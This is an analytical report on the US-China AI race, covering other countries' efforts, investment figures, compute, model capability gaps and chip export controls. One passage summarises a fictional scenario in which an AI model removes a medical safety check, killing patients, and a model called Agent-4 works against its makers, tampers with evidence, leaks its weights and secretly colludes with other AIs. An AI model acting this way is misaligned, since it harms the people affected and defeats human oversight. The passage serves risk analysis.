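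Mistral's finances show that it is still far from the frontier. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. That is a large sum for a European start-up, but Anthropic spends about as much on compute in a month. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* that Mistral also borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, the company plans to have up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, which at current prices would cost more than the company is worth.

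Nvidia supplies Mistral's chips and worked with Mistral to develop Large 4. Whether this disqualifies Mistral as a pole depends on whether France considers the United States a rival. That question would have seemed absurd a few years ago, but many Europeans now want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington, which can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips, could cut them off.

The Gulf states have money and energy, and so far they matter more as investors and hosts for data centres than as developers. The United Arab Emirates has released its own Falcon models since 2023, but its largest project is a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and others, which uses Nvidia chips. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, also buys from Nvidia and has a partnership with Mistral. Chatham House says the war in Iran has put the Gulf's long-term investment in doubt.

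South Korea is stronger in hardware. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make the advanced memory that Nvidia's processors need, so Nvidia and South Korea depend on each other. In 2025 the government chose five teams to develop Korean models, and Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Japan is subsidising domestic cloud services and AI companies and hopes to use its long experience in semiconductors to become more self-sufficient. India has built its own digital payment and identity systems, which could help it spread AI quickly. The Indian start-up Sarvam has used government-subsidised Nvidia chips to train models for Indian languages.

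None of these countries had a model at the frontier by late 2026, and nearly all of them relied on one American chip company, Nvidia. Bego expects such dependence to weaken over time, because a country that uses its control over a technology as a weapon gives others a reason to develop their own. China's chip programme supports her argument, but China has spent many years and enormous sums on it and still buys Nvidia chips when it can. Smaller countries are therefore unlikely to end their dependence much sooner.

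### More rivals, or no single prize

More developers at the frontier would make restraint harder to agree on. If each party to an agreement had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, independently of the others, two parties would both comply 81 per cent of the time, but six would all comply only 53 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have more sites to check, and each government would have more rivals to worry about. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster.

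Having many developers at the frontier could also make winning less valuable. If six developers would all reach the same level within weeks, none could expect to dominate the others, and it would make less sense to take a serious risk to get there first. This effect depends on the followers being close behind. A dozen countries that are a year behind do little to reduce what the leader gains, particularly if AI is improving quickly, but they can still suffer accidents or lose control of dangerous tools. In late 2026 the world looks more like this second case than like a frontier shared by many equals.

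AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how a close race might unfold. The fictional company OpenBrain is one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and more than six months ahead of DeepCent in China. None of the American companies will slow down alone. They also release powerful models early because they need revenue to pay for more compute. Four hospital patients die after a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from medical software to make it faster.

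The deaths alarm the public, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent. When evidence emerges that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. This decision is easier because the United States has a second strong developer, whose model appears to be safer.

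By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later publishes its weights, and more than a dozen governments, including those of Brazil, India and Russia, start running it because they do not want to depend on the United States. For a short time they have frontier AI, but they did not build it and do not control it. They also expect the United States to overtake them because it has far more compute. After an Iranian attack on an American company's data centre, the main powers agree to halt AI development, while the AIs secretly arrange to divide most of outer space among themselves.

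The scenario's main author thinks that a close race makes companies neglect safety, but that releasing powerful models early probably helps by showing the public what AI can do. More varied models could help or hurt, because both trustworthy and dangerous ones become more likely. The story is a poor guide to the net effect. It includes little effect from the extra pressure on safety, because OpenBrain already spent only 3 per cent of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario with a single dominant company. The author is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found the course of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic".

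Even if only American and Chinese companies can build frontier AI today, other countries would matter to any long pause. A developer a year behind the leaders, with enough chips to keep going, could catch up about a year after they stopped. If the pause lasted much longer than that, the United States and China would have to persuade countries such as France and South Korea to join it, or deny them the chips to go further.

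## Government spending and private investment

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do, with published estimates ranging from five to 23 times as much. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of spending and different years. Spending is growing rapidly in both countries. In an arms race in the strict sense, each side spends more because the other does, but most of this growth has other causes.

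### What the United States spends

Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The figure covers venture capital, private equity and similar funding for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes acquisitions, public share offerings and spending from companies' own profits, so it misses most of what Google or Amazon spends on data centres.

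The cloud companies report that money as capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 plans of the four largest spenders: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion expected in January. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts this at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Chatham House puts 2025 spending by the large American cloud companies at more than $300 billion.

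Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of AI spending. It includes Amazon's warehouses, and the company's cloud division accounted for only about 65 per cent of its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. It also includes data centres that American companies build abroad, but it excludes leases that have not started yet. The six largest American companies had committed to more than $820 billion of these leases, according to a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, summarised in Caixin Global (2026).

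Adding private investment to capital expenditure can count the same money twice. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and spend much of it renting computers from cloud companies, so the same dollar can appear first as private investment and later in the budget for a data centre.

The federal government spends very little by comparison. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Scharre used an estimate of $5 billion for defence research on AI in 2020 alone, which is so much higher that the two figures must be based on different definitions of AI spending. Neither covers the budgets for 2025 or 2026. Even if defence and civilian agencies together spent $20 billion on AI in 2026, four times the 2020 defence figure, that would be less than 3 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend.

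### What China spends

Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in China at $12.4 billion in 2025. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than $16 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That is more than Stanford HAI's total for all of 2025, although the two sources use different data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the same three months.

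Much of this Chinese "private" investment is public money. Wang describes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* how foreign investors withdrew as tensions with Washington grew, and new regulations then cut off much of the private money at home. By 2024, state-owned investors were providing 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds. A start-up can therefore raise money from a private fund that got most of its money from the state.

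The best estimate of company spending comes from *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium expects capital expenditure on AI infrastructure to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, up 103 per cent from 2025. The firms it surveyed include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and three state-owned telecoms companies. ByteDance is not listed, but the total evidently includes it, because Rhodium names ByteDance's spending plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026.

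Other estimates are close. Rhodium's growth rate implies about 460 billion yuan for 2025, and China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a Renmin University forecast of 490 billion yuan in spending by technology and telecoms companies that year. Moody's puts spending by China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025 and, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, $140 billion in 2026. An economist at the Japanese bank Nomura told the South China Morning Post that China's annual AI investment was somewhat above 1 trillion yuan.

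State funds are harder to measure. China's main instrument is the government guidance fund, a state-run investment fund meant to earn a return and serve industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites estimates that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The category "AI companies" is very broad. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, which describes the underlying research, refers to 1.4 million AI-related firms, most of which cannot be developing AI models.

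In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. This appears to be the national guidance fund that Wang describes, into which the central government put 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion. Regional governments and private investors are supposed to bring the total to 1 trillion yuan over the fund's lifetime, so comparing $138 billion with one year of American spending exaggerates the Chinese effort several times over. A separate AI fund has 60 billion yuan, and the latest phase of the state semiconductor fund has 344 billion yuan.

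Local governments add their own subsidies, and state-owned banks have begun to offer AI companies what Caixin Global (2026) calls "token loans", which are based on a company's computing power and how much text its models process. These loans are typically worth a few million yuan each. No reliable total exists for local support because, according to Meta-Guide, budgets are opaque and the line between the state and its enterprises is blurred. Meta-Guide also cites a Bank of America projection of 600 billion to 700 billion yuan for all Chinese AI capital expenditure in 2025, including state money. Subtracting the 460 billion to 490 billion yuan that companies were spending leaves 110 billion to 240 billion yuan for everyone else. This is a rough guess because the three estimates were not designed to be combined.

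### Why the ratios differ

The ratios of American to Chinese private AI investment, 12 to 1 for 2024 and 23 to 1 for 2025, come from the same series. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment grew by 160 per cent in the United States in 2025 and by 32 per cent in China. These growth rates imply 2024 investment of about $110 billion in the United States and $9.4 billion in China, a ratio of just under 12 to 1. The ratio roughly doubled in a year because American investment grew much faster than Chinese investment.

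In August 2026, ChinaTechNews (2026) reported an estimate from BMI, a research unit of the credit-rating company Fitch, that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's. The estimate is so close to Stanford HAI's figure for 2025 that BMI probably used the same data. If so, it describes 2025 rather than 2026 and does not independently confirm Stanford HAI's figure.

The claim that China spends "less than a fifth" as much as the United States concerns total spending, which is mostly on infrastructure. It appears without a source in *美国下了一个“宇宙赌注* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It may come from a late-2025 Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by The Bamboo Works, that leading Chinese internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026, or 15 to 20 per cent of what the big American cloud companies would. In September, Rhodium compared its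 $139 billion estimate for China with roughly $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States and reached a percentage in the same range. By then, expected spending had about doubled in both countries.

| United States to China | Year | What the figures cover | What they leave out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 to 1 | 2024 | Private funding for AI companies | Data centres paid for from profits or debt; state funds | Stanford HAI |
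| About 23 to 1 | 2025 | The same | The same | Stanford HAI |
| About 6 to 1 | 2026 | All capital expenditure by leading technology companies | Start-ups; most state funds | Moody's, in Caixin Global |
| 5 to 7 to 1 | 2026 | Spending on AI infrastructure | Most state funds and local subsidies | Rhodium Group |

The infrastructure gap has recently been shrinking in relative terms. Rhodium put American data-centre investment at about ten times China's in 2025, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. The 23-to-1 ratio is therefore a poor summary of the two countries' efforts. Chinese AI has always depended less on venture capital and more on the profits of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

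Counting Chinese state money narrows the spending gap but still leaves the United States far ahead. Spread evenly over 24 years, the $184 billion from guidance funds comes to $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. The true effect could be larger, because the funds have grown, or smaller, because the private figure already includes some of their money. For infrastructure, adding another 240 billion yuan to Rhodium's total for 2026 would raise China's spending from 17 to about 22 per cent of America's.

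None of these comparisons adjusts for purchasing power, and Moody's finds that Chinese data centres cost less to build because land and construction are cheaper. But most of the money goes on equipment. Servers and networking made up about 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. If Chinese companies divide their money in the same way and pay half as much for buildings but the same for equipment, Rhodium's $139 billion would buy what $188 billion buys in the United States, which is 23 per cent of American spending. Including the extra state money would raise the figure to about 30 per cent.

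The gap between the two countries looks much smaller when measured in electricity rather than money. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. But many of these data centres are not used for AI, so their capacity is a poor guide to AI compute.

### Is either side reacting to the other?

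The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with an equation for each side. In his model, a country's stock of arms, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where y is the rival's stock. The constant k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g covers every other motive. If x and y stand for AI infrastructure, g includes the hope of profit and competition between companies at home. Two countries can both build very quickly with k at zero, simply because AI looks profitable in both. In an arms race, k is positive on both sides.

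The AI boom has been too short to estimate k reliably, but the dates of particular decisions give some evidence. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, two Chinese ministries set up the 60-billion-yuan AI fund. Wang treats this as a case of American pressure speeding up Chinese spending. It may be, but the ministries are unlikely to have designed a fund of that size in a few days, so the controls more plausibly affected its timing or size. The controls also restricted trade, so even a direct response to them would not be a response to American spending.

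At the White House on 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart on 27 January. The American plan came first and must have taken months to prepare, although people sometimes treat the two events as moves in one contest. Many American investors initially reacted to DeepSeek by selling Nvidia shares because they thought cheaper models would need fewer chips, whereas in an arms race a rival's success should make people want to spend more.

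Chinese companies and investors responded to DeepSeek with more enthusiasm. In February 2025, Alibaba announced its plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, and a Deutsche Bank strategist quoted in finews.asia's *Now is a Good Time to Buy and Hold China AI* dated the start of a rally in Chinese technology shares to the same month. But DeepSeek was a Chinese company. Its success made AI look like a better investment by showing that Chinese models could compete, and it gave Alibaba a strong new rival at home. Both effects belong in the g term of Richardson's model.

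Over a longer period, Chinese companies have not tried to match American spending. According to an article translated in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, four American companies had capital expenditure of 5.36 trillion yuan over five years, while seven Chinese internet companies spent 630 billion, and the gap was growing. Tencent's spending fell during 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

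Chinese spending then rose sharply in 2026, when domestic factories were producing more chips and the US government was making it easier to buy Nvidia's H200. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 527 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *阿里腾讯字节加码算力投入 国产基础设施迎订单高峰* (2026). The supply of chips explains this timing much better than fear of American data centres does. Spending that rose partly because the United States agreed to sell China chips does not fit the arms-race scenario well.

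The companies mostly give commercial reasons for their spending. Alibaba attributes its spending to customer demand and, in part, to rising component prices. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) also cites the rising cost of memory, so some of the increase bought no extra computing power. Feng adds that ByteDance is giving a larger share of its budget to Chinese chips because of geopolitical risk. The rivalry with Washington thus affected what ByteDance bought more clearly than how much it spent.

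Competition within each country is easier to see. A commentator in 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) describes an AI arms race in which only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can still afford to compete across the whole industry, and whoever stops first falls behind. This resembles Richardson's reaction term, but between companies in the same country. In the United States, Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2026 that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity", and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Executives naturally talk about profit to investors and about China to politicians. Since investors provide nearly all the money, what executives tell them is probably the better guide to why companies invest.

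The best evidence of a reaction is the Chinese state's funding of its chip industry. Wang links the 2019 phase of the state semiconductor fund to the shock of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go players, and the 2024 phase to the release of ChatGPT. American export controls have since given Beijing a much stronger reason to fund domestic chips. Some Chinese economists want to go further. In July 2026, a commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argued that China must urgently catch up with American capital expenditure, using state funds and bank credit, and that some wasted projects would be acceptable. If Beijing took that advice, k would clearly be positive for China.

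There is less evidence of a reaction on the American side. Fear of China has influenced export controls, permits and regulation, but the federal government spends too little on AI for its budget to drive the build-up. So far the two countries' investment booms are mostly separate, though both began with the same advances in AI. The clearest reaction is China's spending on chips, which is a response more to American restrictions than to American data centres.

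### How governments come to underwrite private spending

Governments can become responsible for private AI spending without deciding to fund it. Suppose a company borrows heavily to build data centres and the returns disappoint. Normally, its lenders would take losses and the company would stop building. But if officials think its failure would help a rival country, they have a reason to step in with contracts, loans or guarantees. Lenders who expect this help will charge less interest from the start, so the company can build more, and officials will find its failure even harder to accept. Chatham House thinks treating AI as a security matter could keep spending high for longer in this way.

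In the United States this is still mainly an expectation. The president announced Stargate, but its funding was private. An American government would have reasons to prevent a crash even without China, because so many people's savings now depend on AI companies. The 虎嗅网 essay on America's "cosmic bet" says these companies make up more than 40 per cent of the American stock market's value, again without naming a source. Arguments about security would make a rescue easier to defend in Congress. Forecasters have also tried to estimate how likely Washington is to go further and lead an AI project itself.

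In China, the government invests early. According to Wang, the national fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private managers. The national fund can wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results to show before they move. They often require companies to invest locally in return for funding. When Beijing names a priority, local officials all tend to back the same things. Chinese developers and officials proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and many of the resulting facilities have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

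Beijing has complained about this waste but has done little to stop it. According to Wang, the government can tolerate investors' losses because having too many companies chase the same customers makes AI cheaper and spreads it faster, which serves its aims. Electric cars followed this pattern. About 500 Chinese ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 closed, but the survivors' cars became cheap enough to win markets abroad. The method may suit frontier AI less well, since 100 small developers cannot easily combine their chips into one large training run.

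### If AI valuations fell

American companies are already under financial strain. By Fitzgerald's count, the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In late October 2026, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped almost 13 per cent in a day. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts the lost value at $500 billion. Yet Alphabet kept its spending plans for 2026 and still expects a significant increase in 2027. Its $924 billion in future purchase commitments would also make it difficult to stop spending quickly.

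A longer fall in valuations would probably hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers first, because they depend most on new money from investors. If they rented fewer computers, the cloud companies would lose revenue while carrying much more debt than before. Rhodium finds that five large American companies borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Bond investors could therefore slow the American build-up even if shareholders remained patient.

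China would not necessarily gain. Its companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, so a fall in share prices would quickly make it harder for them to raise money. Alibaba planned a share sale worth about $10 billion in August 2026, and ByteDance has signed a loan agreement for $29.6 billion, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

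Chinese AI also earns much less. All of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, according to Rhodium figures in ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them, and it covers less than 8 per cent of this year's spending on infrastructure. Stan's *China’s AI financing gap* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder on the result: "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects shortages of finance to matter more than shortages of chips in the long run.

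The investment bank Jefferies is more optimistic about the big Chinese companies. It argues, as described in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), that Alibaba and Tencent can recover their investment through better advertising and online shopping, while American cloud companies have to sell computing services. This describes Microsoft fairly well, but Google and Meta also have enormous advertising businesses. The argument also does not apply to independent Chinese developers, which have no shops or social networks to support them.

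State support could soften a fall in investment in China, but the money may not go where it would most help frontier AI. Rhodium expects public money to keep going mainly to chips. However, ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that the state semiconductor fund was negotiating in May to lead a funding round for DeepSeek, which would be its first public investment in a language-model company. Enthusiasm for data centres may also be fading. In November, Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reported that an official Communist Party publication had warned against building them without enough demand.

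Even if a severe crash halved data-centre investment in the United States to $400 billion, and China's stayed at $139 billion, the United States would still spend almost three times as much. Chinese developers could gain customers for their cheaper models, but they would also have fewer new American models to distil.

A crash could also turn the two investment booms into something closer to an arms race. With private investors gone, companies in both countries would ask their governments to pay for the next data centres, and their most persuasive argument would be that the other country's government was already doing so.

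## How close Chinese developers are to American ones

The best Chinese models in late 2026 are probably four to nine months behind the best American ones. The gap in compute is far wider. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power this year as Nvidia. Chinese developers have partly made up for having less compute by getting more out of each chip and by learning from American models. American companies are now trying to stop them learning this way.

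### Model ability, in points and in months

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index. In early December 2026, according to 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47. It had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, before Artificial Analysis changed the tests in late October, so much of its fall reflects the new tests. The changes added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that the company keeps private.

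The 18-point gap can't be converted directly into months, because the new version of the index has too short a history. The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for estimating the gap in months. On that index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

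The size of the gap in months depends on how it is measured. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.0, in March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it with 145.3 that July. By that measure China was four months behind. On 1 December DeepSeek released V3.2, which scores 144.6, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 154.0. Dividing the 9.4-point difference by the frontier's speed of 14 points a year gives eight months. The first method measures how long Chinese developers took to reach an earlier American level, while the second measures how far they were from the current one. The scores are also uncertain, and at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges for V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gap could have been as small as 4 points or as large as 18.

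The same problem affects figures from 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months, so either the frontier had sped up or the two averages measure slightly different things. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also gives four months, citing a Mozilla report. By late November the estimates were longer. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the lag could be up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes an American lead that had grown to nine months, from between three and six.

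Percentages are a poor way to express the gap, because how much a given percentage matters depends on the scale. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford HAI's annual index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 1,679 on a ranking in which people compare models' web programming, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, a lead of 2.9 per cent. If the ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57 per cent of the time. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, Kimi K3 got about 39 per cent right, while some American models got close to 90.

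### Why the scores can mislead

Chinese developers looked almost level with American ones when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but it also mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which could restore some of the lead. By December, no Chinese model was in the top ten.

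Public rankings can include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, so a comparison of public models that month would have underestimated the American lead. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but a company that is behind and wants customers has strong reasons to release quickly, while a leader has more freedom to hold a powerful model back for testing. Comparisons of released models therefore probably understate the American lead, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

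Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of Chinese models. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a well-known test, and a model trained to imitate a stronger one's answers may do well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If so, Kimi K3 arrived in July at about the expected time and was not a sudden jump.

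Rankings can also overstate the gap. The new Artificial Analysis tests give more weight to long programming and research tasks, so a Chinese model that is nearly as good as American ones at ordinary office work can score much worse. A ranking taken soon after several American releases will exaggerate the usual gap. The October change is still a reason to take the larger gap seriously, because long independent work matters most for automating AI research, and developers can't train models on private questions.

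### Compute

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, because a building can only run as much computing equipment as it can cool. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment, and three of them appeared to be operating. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

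They then converted the chips into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

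One data centre is an imperfect guide to a whole country, particularly when Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Chip production gives a broader picture. Epoch AI estimates it as follows for 2026, comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total compute, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
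| Speed of one chip in 4-bit arithmetic, in quadrillions of operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth of one chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price of one chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

By these figures, Colossus 2 alone has more compute than all the chips Huawei will make this year. The gap in real performance is probably wider than the table suggests, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system, with 384 in its CloudMatrix compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack.

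Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The 910C used memory from South Korea and processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese factories should be making much more memory by then, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Forecasts that far ahead could easily be wrong, and Huawei had already presented a faster roadmap by September, when *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised this work.

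China has an advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of the country's power supply, including giant floating wind turbines, that could help it narrow the AI gap. But electricity is a poor substitute for chips. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, so matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts, or a tenth of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues attribute to all Chinese data centres. China could probably supply that much power, but it would also need nearly 1.6 million chips, more than Huawei will make in 2026. Abundant power will help China much more if its chip factories catch up.

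In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training a model is harder than inference, which means running a finished model for users, because training requires tens of thousands of chips to work together closely. One version of the Ascend 950 is specialised for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, since this needs less of the scarce fast memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. There are signs of change, however. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim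 by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Using Huawei chips for inference also leaves DeepSeek more Nvidia capacity for training.

### Cost

Chinese developers often lead on price. The Mozilla report found their open-weight models drastically cheaper to use than American ones. But users care about the cost of a finished task. A model that costs a fifth as much per attempt and succeeds half as often costs 40 per cent as much per success, and the saving shrinks further if a person has to check every attempt. Chinese flagship models are also becoming less of a bargain. thezvi thought Kimi K3's price kept it from filling the role of the smaller, cheaper open models.

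Chinese companies also use much less computation for training. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored only 5 points lower three months later. xAI used more than 100 times as much for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi, and Grok 4 scored only about 2 points higher. The American figures are speculative and exclude failed experiments. The lower Chinese figures are partly a sign of good engineering, but Chinese companies also benefit from following, because they can skip many experiments once the leader has shown what works.

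Computing power costs more in China. At the prices in the table, one H100-equivalent costs about $40,000 from Huawei and $16,000 from Nvidia. Memory bandwidth costs about the same from either company, so Huawei's chips are most competitive for the parts of inference that depend on it. Chinese developers offer cheap models despite paying more for computing power, but they would find this harder if they had to pay for all the experiments that American companies run.

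### From chip exports to remote access

Since its first broad export controls in October 2022, the United States has tightened its rules unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It later permitted some sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad or get them through what Axios calls extensive smuggling networks.

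A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rentals. The Commerce Department agency that issued it says remote computing should not be a way around existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, far below the tens of thousands of chips a developer needs to train a frontier model.

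The rule also covers chips already abroad. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. To limit smuggling, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The same rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

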